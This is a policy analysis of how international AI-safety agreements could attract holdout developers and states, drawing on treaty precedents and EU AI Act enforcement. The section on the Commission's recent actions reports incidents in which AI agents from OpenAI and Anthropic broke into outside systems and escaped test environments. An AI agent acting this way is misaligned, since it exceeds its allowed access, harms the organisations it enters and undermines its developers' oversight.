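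Deterrence in this sense is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state would still have about a 68 percent chance of success if it cheated, and would hold back only because the gamble was no better than complying. To reduce that chance to 10 percent at a cost that states would accept, monitors would need about 41 months to find the project.

States also have to monitor their own developers. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A state that can't see what its own developers are doing can't prove to anyone else that they comply. The model also predicts that verification becomes less effective as both sides come to believe that such AI is near, because little time remains to punish cheating. A government that wants the option of restraint should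 therefore build its domestic oversight well before any negotiations.

On the present evidence, Martin and Kelly are right that restraint could serve both countries, but the conditions for it do not yet exist. Neither government has the necessary inspections in place, and they disagree about how severe the danger is. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) recommends the less ambitious aim of making the race safer without slowing it. A system of mutual warnings about accidents or very large training runs would require each state to give up much less than a limit on capabilities would. War on the Rocks cautions that a leader expecting a small advantage to become permanent would have no reason to join even a warning system. For a leader without that expectation, warnings are probably the best place to start, and they need only two participating states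 to be useful.

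## Why do some developers and states decline, and what terms bring them in later?

Two states are enough to start a warning system, but most agreements on frontier AI attracted fewer members than their sponsors wanted. Some of the developers and states that declined have explained why.

### The reasons they give

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers", went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back frontier models in Europe. The complaint about uncertainty is a little odd, because the European Commission intended the code to give developers a clearer way to comply than the Act's general wording offers. But a company could reasonably fear that signing would commit it to more than the law requires.

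Two weeks later, xAI said it would sign the code's safety and security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". A negotiator can do more with this refusal than with most because xAI named the provisions it objected to.

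The American government declined to give a clear reason for not signing the 2025 Paris summit statement, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the nearest thing to an explanation. Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned against working with authoritarian governments, which eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration* took to mean China. The statement regulated nothing, so his first warning is a weak reason for not signing it. Olson suspected the real reason was fear of China after DeepSeek's sudden success a few weeks earlier.

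The British government declined to sign the same statement because it wanted the text to do more. A spokesperson told CNBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

In 2026 the Americans were more specific. France, which held the G7 presidency, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) relays Politico Europe's reporting on the dispute. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the Senate in Paris that Washington would not join a statement with the other six members and had asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. President Trump's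 general position was already clear. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his September call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's stance.

China's best-known objection is to exclusive groups. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries by ideology, according to the American public broadcaster VOA (2026). When the partnership was founded, the State Department had said it did not aim to isolate any one country. Mao's objection can't explain why China stayed out of the Paris Call, which anyone may join.

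No public explanation has emerged from Google, Meta or xAI for their absence from the Paris Call.

The table sorts the explanations by kind. "Implied" means the reason comes from a speech or from context, and the developer or state did not link it to its decision to decline.

| Refuser and text | Cost | Legal uncertainty | Rivalry | Distrust of the host | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, EU code | Stated | Stated | – | – | Stated |
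| xAI, two chapters of the EU code | Stated | – | – | – | Stated |
| United States, 2025 Paris statement | Implied | – | Implied | – | Implied |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Paris statement | – | – | – | – | Stated |
| United States, G7 testing group | Stated | – | – | – | Stated |
| China, supply-chain declaration | – | – | Implied | Stated | – |

Objections to content are the most common reason for declining, but they often conflict. If the French had cut the 2025 statement down to suit Vance, it would have been even less acceptable to the British. Distrust of the host is harder to detect, because diplomats seldom admit to it. The Americans and the British had some grounds for distrust in 2025, since President Macron spent the day before the signing urging investors to choose France and Europe over the United States and Britain, but neither government gave that as its reason.

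A developer may also want to cooperate but face objections from its home state. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the American government was refusing to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation. Six weeks later, both companies signed the Paris Call, in which they promised to support such evaluations. Offering the companies better terms would not remove this kind of obstacle.

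### Terms for joining late

The simplest arrangement is open signature, in which a latecomer adds its name to the existing text. The Paris Call works this way. So did the 2025 statement, at least briefly. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Existing members give up almost nothing under open signature, because a new name changes none of their duties. Latecomers get the same terms as early signatories, with no penalty for delay. If Google signed the Paris Call in 2028, it would accept the same text as Microsoft but would have skipped two years of disclosures. The sponsors could correct this by asking latecomers to publish what they would have disclosed had they signed at the start.

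States negotiate their entry to the World Trade Organization under Article XII of its founding agreement, which lets a state join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". The applicant first describes its trade laws to a working party open to all members. Any member can demand tariff cuts in separate talks, and the applicant must extend any concession it makes to one member to all the others. The members then approve the final package, formally by a two-thirds majority and in practice by consensus, and the applicant ratifies it.

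These talks are slow. China's took fifteen years, counting from its 1986 request to rejoin GATT, and Russia's took nineteen. They take up the time of existing members' officials, and a single member can delay them, as Georgia did with Russia's until the two countries settled a dispute about monitoring trade across their contested border. But countries do not get better terms by waiting. China had to accept conditions that no founding member faced, including a rule that for twelve years made it easier for others to restrict its exports.

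WTO members could demand so much from applicants because applicants wanted access to their markets. If an AI agreement offers nothing as valuable, negotiated entry would suit a small developer that wants the reputation of membership, but a leading developer would probably decline to join.

xAI's partial signature of the EU code is an example of joining by chapter. The 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons has a similar structure, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and so on. A state must accept at least two of them to join. The United States joined in 1995 with two and accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, so a partial member can take on more over time. The existing members have to live with uneven duties, which makes it harder to compare signatories and to know who owes what to whom. Joining by chapter gives no particular advantage to latecomers,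 but it does let any party avoid the part it finds most burdensome. xAI happened to accept the chapter on severe risks. To make sure of that result, drafters can make the safety chapter compulsory and leave the rest optional.

Longer deadlines helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply. Existing members accepted some extra pollution and some competition from factories still using the cheaper chemicals. Eligibility depended on consumption, so a country could not gain the extra ten years by joining late.

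Ten years to comply would be far too long for frontier models, but a shorter period could help a developer that has to build its testing and security from very little. The period should run from the date the rules take effect. If the rules take effect in January 2028 and allow twelve months to comply, a developer that signs in October 2028 would have three months left. If its twelve months began on signature, it would have until October 2029, and other developers would see that waiting had gained it nine months.

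The ozone treaty's members also helped developing countries pay for compliance. China and India had refused to join without financial help, and in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more, intended mainly for China and India, if further countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, nearly all of it from industrialised countries.

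China and India did gain by holding out. But the fund also paid developing countries that had ratified early, such as Mexico, so those countries had no reason to regret joining when they did. A similar fund could pay for testing at a small developer, or train evaluators for a government that has none. It would not persuade the main outsiders in frontier AI to join, because they are among the richest companies and states in the world.

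The last inducement is a say in future rules. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, a state that joins later gets a vote on future measures once it conducts substantial research on the continent. China joined in 1983 and had its vote by 1985. The original members had to share control, but newcomers could not reopen earlier decisions. An AI agreement could give a vote to any signatory that submits its models for independent testing.

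Letting an outsider rewrite existing rules is a much larger concession. Suppose a rule costs each developer $10 million a year. One developer stays out for two years, and the members then soften the rule so that it costs $6 million a year, to get the holdout to sign. The holdout has saved $20 million and from then on pays the same as everyone else, so the members have good reason to hold out next time.

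Developers seem to care who writes the rules. Meta rejected a code drawn up under EU supervision and, fourteen months later, signed the White House Accord, which Stan reports was drafted by Meta's own chief executive. The accord may be easier to comply with, which could also explain why Meta signed. Consulting likely holdouts before the text is final gives them a say without rewarding delay, although they may use it to weaken the text for everyone.

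### The seabed agreement of 1994

The most thorough rewriting of a treaty to benefit outsiders concerned mining on the ocean floor. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters as well as the deep seabed. Under Part XI, seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and an International Seabed Authority licenses mining. The original text also gave the authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on commercial terms, and the authority could limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

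President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on seabed mining production, the small American role in decisions, and the possibility that later amendments could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Most other industrial states did not ratify. By November 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. It was due to take effect a year later without the states that had the mining technology and would have paid most of the International Seabed Authority's budget.

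The UN secretary-general had begun informal talks with both sides in 1990. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement on the implementation of Part XI by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Although its title mentioned only implementation, the agreement removed most of what Reagan had objected to. It ended compulsory technology transfer, the production limits, and governments' obligation to finance the Enterprise's mines. It also let the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, the United States, claim a seat on the authority's council, and it allowed groups of states with common interests to block the council's decisions.

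The negotiators also avoided having two versions in force at once. States must read the agreement and Part XI as a single instrument, and the agreement prevails if they conflict. Any state that ratifies the convention now accepts the agreement too. States that had already ratified the convention could simply sign the agreement, and would be bound a year after its adoption unless they objected.

Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Russia and China all joined within four years, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part in the authority as a provisional member until 1998, but the Senate has never voted on ratification. Its foreign relations committee approved the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but in 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block the required two-thirds majority. Some objected to provisions that the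 1994 talks had not changed, such as payments to the authority from oil and gas production on the outer continental shelf.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit. The firm had spent years preparing to mine through the authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The members had rewritten their treaty for the United States, which still had not joined and was now offering their contractors a way around it.

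The rewriting was probably worth it, because without it the authority might have had neither money nor the participation of most states able to mine. But it rewarded delay, since the countries that ratified first gave up the terms they had ratified for. The members also made their concessions before the United States had ratified, and could not take them back when it failed to. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make a concession to a particular state take effect only when that state ratifies. They should also find out early what that state's legislature will accept, because satisfying its administration is not enough.

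The comparison fails because the timing is different. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in 1982 or in 1994, so twelve years of argument did little harm. Frontier developers are already releasing models, and if the members of an AI agreement left the rules unsettled for even a tenth of that time, they would lose track of what they were regulating.

### The 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace

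France has used open signature before. In November 2018, President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding text with nine principles. The principles include protecting the basic infrastructure of the internet, preventing interference in elections and stopping private companies from hacking back at attackers. About fifty states and several hundred companies and other organisations supported it within days, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

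Three years later, in November 2021, Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support during a visit to Paris. By then about eighty states had joined, but China and Russia still had not. The United States had a new president who wanted to repair relations with allies, and a ransomware attack that May had shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the East Coast's fuel. The French had not rewritten the principles or offered the United States anything in return.

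Because the text stayed open for signature, the United States could join later without negotiation or embarrassment. This did not disadvantage the other signatories or reward the United States for waiting. But American support probably changed little in practice, because the text does not provide for inspections and the government already agreed with most of the principles.

Like the 2018 call, the Paris Call of 2026 is an open text hosted by France, and the United States is again absent at the start. A future administration may well sign it, but France can do little to speed that up, and another three-year wait would be about six times as long as American developers' lead over Chinese ones. Companies may also be harder to attract this time. Google and Facebook (now Meta) signed the 2018 text at its launch, but that text mostly concerned what attackers should not do. The new one asks developers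 to disclose the risks of their own products and prepare to shut them down.

### Research, testing and computing as inducements

Most proposals to make an AI agreement more attractive would give members access to shared test results, research or computing.

Shared testing was the main benefit of the G7 group that France proposed. It would have helped governments with few experts, but the United States has the leading developers on its territory and prefers its own assessments. Companies can benefit from government testing because officials know things about weapons that developers cannot lawfully know. But refusing to test an outsider's model would mostly harm the public, so governments should offer testing to any developer willing to accept it. They will therefore have to withhold some other benefit from developers that stay outside the agreement.

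Access to a powerful model is easier to withhold. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool computing, researchers and data to build frontier models. Members would have guaranteed, cheap access to the results and could receive licensing rights in proportion to their contributions, similar to the proportional contributions states make to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Countries that wanted less involvement could join as research partners.

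Events since then have made guaranteed access more attractive. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction and pleaded with the United States to share cutting-edge AI. He also promised more money for France's own industry in case cooperation broke down.

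It is less clear that the partnership could reach the frontier. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, about 7 percent of the American total. The EU plans five large centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion and project that a single leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. On those figures, the EU's money would buy roughly one such cluster. They caution that these cost projections are unreliable, and argue that the partnership need not match American spending because DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less.

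Their case on talent is weaker than it looks. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as working in or coming from countries other than the United States and China, including people who left home long ago and have careers in California. Some would return for an ambitious public project, but the figure doesn't show how many.

The partnership would also depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. If the United States opposed the project, it could restrict chip sales, which would leave the partnership with less to offer.

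The offer of joint development would appeal most to countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. It would do little for Google or Meta, which have far more computing power than the partnership would. DeepSeek might want more chips, but the members could hardly supply them without breaking American export rules. So the blueprint could bring more middle powers into a safety agreement without bringing in the most important outsiders. The middle powers' membership would still be useful because they have data centres, customers and testing institutes.

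Joint development could also make the race worse by adding another competitor. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports a December agreement among eight European groups whose declared aim is to "win the AI race". A partnership with that aim would have the same reasons as other competitors to cut corners on safety. Abecassis and colleagues make responsible development a goal of their proposed partnership but leave the detailed terms to the founding members. The founders should give members access to the models only if they accept independent testing and report incidents, and should suspend the licence of any member that stops doing so.

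Legal certainty may be a better offer to companies. ABC Color and Global News report that the governments that signed the Paris Call want clear liability rules partly to give companies certainty. This addresses Meta's stated complaint about the EU code more directly than anything else on offer. A government could, for example, tell its courts to treat compliance with an agreed standard as evidence of reasonable care. It should not grant immunity, because accident victims would then bear the cost of the inducement. The offer would have limited value for an American developer, since none of the six signatory governments can change how American courts decide a claim.

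## Can an outside developer be treated as a member if it meets the same standards?

A developer can refuse to sign an agreement and still do everything it requires. Meta, for instance, could follow the EU's code of practice without signing it. The members, or the authority behind the agreement, then have to decide whether to treat the developer as a member. Doing so rewards good conduct by companies that won't join or whose home state won't, but it also removes one reason to join.

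### Equivalence, port rules and conditional benefits

The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties, but Article 4(8) allows an exception for a non-party that submits its data and convinces a meeting of the parties that it fully complies. The parties made this exception for Colombia in 1992, and Colombia joined the following year. An outsider has little reason to rely on the exception for long, because it accepts the same limits and reporting as a party but has no vote.

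A ship is normally regulated by its flag state, the state where its owner has registered it. But under Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, parties must apply the convention's requirements to ships from non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that these ships get "no more favourable treatment". Port inspectors usually accept the certificate carried by a ship from a party unless they have clear grounds to doubt it. A ship from a non-party has no such certificate, so inspectors have to examine the ship itself. They can do this, and hold an unfit ship in port until it is safe to sail, without the flag state's consent.

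Some of the Tokyo Round codes, a set of optional trade agreements from 1979, offered conditional benefits. Governments that signed the procurement code opened many public contracts to each other's suppliers and could still exclude everyone else's. The United States applied the subsidies code similarly. It promised not to put extra duties on subsidised imports unless they harmed an American industry, but only for countries that had accepted comparable obligations. In 1980 it withheld this protection from India, which had signed the code, because it thought India had promised too little. India complained to GATT, and the United States extended the protection the next year.

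| Form | What the outsider must do | Who decides | Who can qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (Montreal Protocol) | Comply fully and submit data | A meeting of the parties | A state |
| Port rules (MARPOL) | Meet the standard whenever it enters port | The port's inspectors | A single ship |
| Conditional benefits (Tokyo Round codes) | Accept the same obligations in return | Each member | A state |

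Only the port rules help a careful company whose government stays out. Under a treaty modelled on MARPOL, DeepSeek could bring a model to market in a member state by passing the same tests as developers from member states, even if China had refused to join. Under a copy of Article 4(8), the Chinese government would have to apply for equivalent treatment, and DeepSeek could do nothing if the government declined. Drafters who prefer equivalence should therefore let individual developers apply for it.

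Like the Berne safeguard, all three forms need a benefit that members can withhold, and the Paris Call offers none.

### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system that judges states and leaves the judging of developers to them. It would work as follows:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization, which works out minimum safety standards with national regulators.
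2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. One version would require licences for large models, for the firms that train them and for large data centres. The suggested threshold for models is 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act. Data centres could not supply computing power to unlicensed firms.
3. The organisation checks that each state has adopted the standards and can enforce them, and certifies the states that pass.
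4. Certified states refuse to import AI products, or goods that incorporate AI, if any part of the AI supply chain is in an uncertified state.
5. Certified states also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI products to uncertified states.
6. In the strictest version, a state must write both bans into its own law to be certified at all.

Punishing a treaty violator takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to another. The last step is meant to address this. If the bans are already law everywhere, a government has to make an effort to avoid enforcing them, and doing so puts its own certificate at risk.

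Much of this comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground airlines. National regulators do that, as Trager and colleagues explain. The American regulator can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that country's oversight inadequate, and China and the EU have related rules.

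Suppose a developer in an uncertified state licenses its model to a carmaker in a certified one. The developer could no longer sell the model in certified states, and the carmaker could not export cars that use it to other certified states. The developer would also have trouble buying chips. Its safety record would make no difference, because the organisation certifies only states. The developer could move to a certified state or press its government to seek certification. A government with no AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but would still have to punish violations itself.

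Under this proposal, an outside developer that met every standard would still be an outsider. This is because inspectors from an international body would see trade secrets, and states with leading developers worry about those secrets reaching rivals. If each state inspects its own developers, the international body needs to see much less.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Software is harder to stop at a border than aircraft, so export controls would have to develop further. Powerful states disagree about AI regulation more than they did about aviation or nuclear power, and some might use the monitoring to study their rivals' models. The strictest version would take more political will to launch, and if one or two large markets left, others could follow and the arrangement could weaken or collapse. The plan also assumes agreement on minimum standards, and it covers only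 civilian AI.

The difficulty of getting started seems the most serious of these. If the United States stayed out, the certified states would have to do without American models and imported goods that use them. That might have been bearable in 2023, but so many products now contain an American model that a ban by a small group of certified states would mostly harm those states. The import ban makes sense only once the United States has joined, or if it applies at first to a short list of products.

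### Good companies in badly regulated states

The EU's air-safety rules show how individual companies can be exempted from a ban on a whole state. In 2007 the EU banned every Indonesian airline because it did not trust the country's regulator. Two years later it readmitted Garuda, the national carrier, and three smaller airlines that had shown they met international standards. It kept most of the others banned for years and lifted the last restrictions in 2018. An AI organisation could likewise exempt a developer in an uncertified state if the developer accepted direct monitoring.

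Treating an outside developer as a member works less well when its home state can override its promises. EU privacy law makes it easy to send personal data to countries whose protection the EU considers adequate. The United States as a whole did not qualify, so from 2000 the EU accepted individual American companies that promised to follow European principles. The EU's highest court struck down that arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could access the data regardless of the companies' promises. A third version has been in use since 2023.

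A developer might promise to let evaluators in, and its government might then order it to keep them out. The French press reported roughly this about Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Any exemption for a single developer should therefore end as soon as its home state blocks an inspection.

### What the EU promised signatories

The EU's system resembles MARPOL more than certification, because the AI Act binds any developer that sells in the EU, whether or not it has signed the code of practice.

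Lawyers differ on what a developer gains by signing the code. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, says that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* says that following the code does not by itself guarantee compliance. The Act's text supports the more cautious reading. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but reserve the legal presumption for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

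In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories keep to the code, that they would benefit from greater trust, and that it might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. For the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Developers that did not sign the code must show by other adequate means that they comply. The Commission suggested that they compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since it would know less about how they worked. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright.

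This is a fairly generous form of equivalence, because a single company can qualify without a vote by the members or help from its home state. Non-signatories have the same legal duties as signatories but must explain more fully how they meet them.

In practice the difference may be smaller still. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, Meta will still have to measure itself against the code it did not sign. Meta could answer that the law requires it to comply only with the Act. Its complaint that the code goes beyond the Act would then matter, because the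 Commission could not fine it for ignoring a part of the code that has no basis in the Act.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

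Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

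Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty received those on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than thirty in the copyright group alone, though that may be the total for both groups. The Commission has not published a list, but Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission questioned the Chinese developers even though China has no part in the EU's rules.

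It then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. *The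 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

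OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, so signing does not protect a developer from investigation. The Commission's promise of greater trust could still have value, since both companies had serious accidents and any regulator would have questioned them. A fair test would compare signatories and non-signatories with similar records, but that comparison is not possible yet because the Commission has not said publicly how it has treated Meta or DeepSeek.

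The AI Office also has limited staff. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office this small has good reason to want every developer to use the same template, because each non-signatory that demonstrates compliance in its own way takes up time that staff could have spent testing models.

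### Combining the markets of middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to use their markets in a similar way. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their October 2026 article for Project Syndicate, in which they propose that these countries make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests before release and on independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr hope a common programme will be ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

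An example shows why the markets have to be combined. Suppose a developer makes $100 million a year in profit in each of six countries, and testing and auditing would cost it $250 million a year. If only one country required them, the developer would leave that country. If all six required them and accepted the same results, the developer would pay $250 million to keep $600 million. It would still pay if three countries dropped the requirement, but not if four did. If each country required its own tests, complying in all six would cost $1.5 billion, and the developer would leave them all.

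The countries would therefore have to accept each other's tests, which is harder than agreeing that testing is a good idea. The EU's rules would be the easiest starting point, since they are already in force and developers are preparing evidence for them. Japan or Brazil could accept an evaluation that satisfied the EU's AI Office.

Two cases from Italy suggest how developers might respond. In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the same regulator questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block. One country changed the behaviour of a developer that wanted its customers, at least when the changes were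 easy to make, but not that of a developer that claimed to have no business there.

The main objection is that middle powers may need the models more than the developers need the customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes these countries' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere, and that they cannot match the two leaders in every part of the technology. A government that shut out the best models would also hurt businesses in its own country. In June, the American government showed it was willing to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models for its own reasons. It might also retaliate. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

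Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, goes further and argues that AI safety advocates in middle powers should shift their focus from global governance to national interests. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues nearly the opposite, that it is now up to middle powers to build safety frameworks, but that they should work closely with the Silicon Valley companies.

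LaForge and Orr have the better argument as long as the conditions stay modest. Testing and audits are a small burden for a large developer compared with losing access to six big markets, and most leading developers already accept some of both. But a developer told to slow down or stop training could lose its position in every market, including its home market, and would probably give up the six instead. Political agreement may be harder to get than the developers' consent, since Japan would not sign even the voluntary Paris Call.

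### Getting evaluators in

Treating an outside developer as a member requires evidence that it meets the same standards, and the developer holds much of that evidence. A tester with an ordinary account can see how a finished model answers, but needs the developer's cooperation to find out what the model could do without its safeguards or how well the developer protects its weights.

Signatories to the EU's code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Non-signatories have made no such promise, but the Act gives the Commission a right to test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts. A company that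 refuses can be fined, but only if it has business in Europe.

Even with access, the Commission relies heavily on what developers choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three policy groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

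Audits required by domestic law could help an outside developer show that it meets the same standards. MINT Lab reports that an Illinois law signed in July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to get independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. If the EU accepted a sound Illinois audit as part of a developer's evidence, an American company that disliked the code could show that it meets the standards without letting in European inspectors. The EU would have to satisfy itself that the auditors were independent and had seen enough, and a published summary would not be sufficient for that.

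### Models that stay inside the company

A market rule does not cover a model that its developer keeps off the market. Under the Act's preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. A developer could therefore use its strongest model for its own research for months without taking on these duties.

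The summer's incidents fall close to this gap because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all. Constantin writes that lawyers told the press the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that an agent attacking a real company counts as such testing. But the drafters had planned trials in mind, so this argument could fail in court.

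MARPOL suggests a way to narrow the gap. Larger ships must record how they handle oily waste, and inspectors can ask for the record in port. American courts have repeatedly fined shipping companies for presenting false records, even when the crew dumped the oil far outside American waters. A market rule for AI could likewise require any developer selling in the market to record its internal training runs, tests and accidents, and could penalise false records. The regulator would not need power over the laboratory itself. The rule would still not cover a developer that sold nothing in the market. It would also depend on developers knowing what their own agents had done, and Virkkunen says they do not always know.

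### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model without an importer. A company or a criminal in Italy can download the files from a server abroad in a few hours and run them on rented chips. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so the developer's duties are clear enough. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, but that does not delete the copies people already have.

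A market rule can still reach the businesses that use an open model. Cloud providers and software companies have offices and customers to lose, so most would stop offering a model that a regulator had banned. That would keep an untested model out of hospitals and banks. It would do very little to stop people planning cyberattacks or weapons, because they would not buy from a law-abiding supplier anyway.

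Open weights do make testing easier. A regulator can test an open model without asking the developer, and can remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The American government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Members of an agreement could routinely test every powerful open model from an outside developer and warn the likely targets of any threats they found. The warning would come after release, so they would need to run the tests within days.

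## Can outsiders be cut off from chips, models and markets, and does it change their behaviour?

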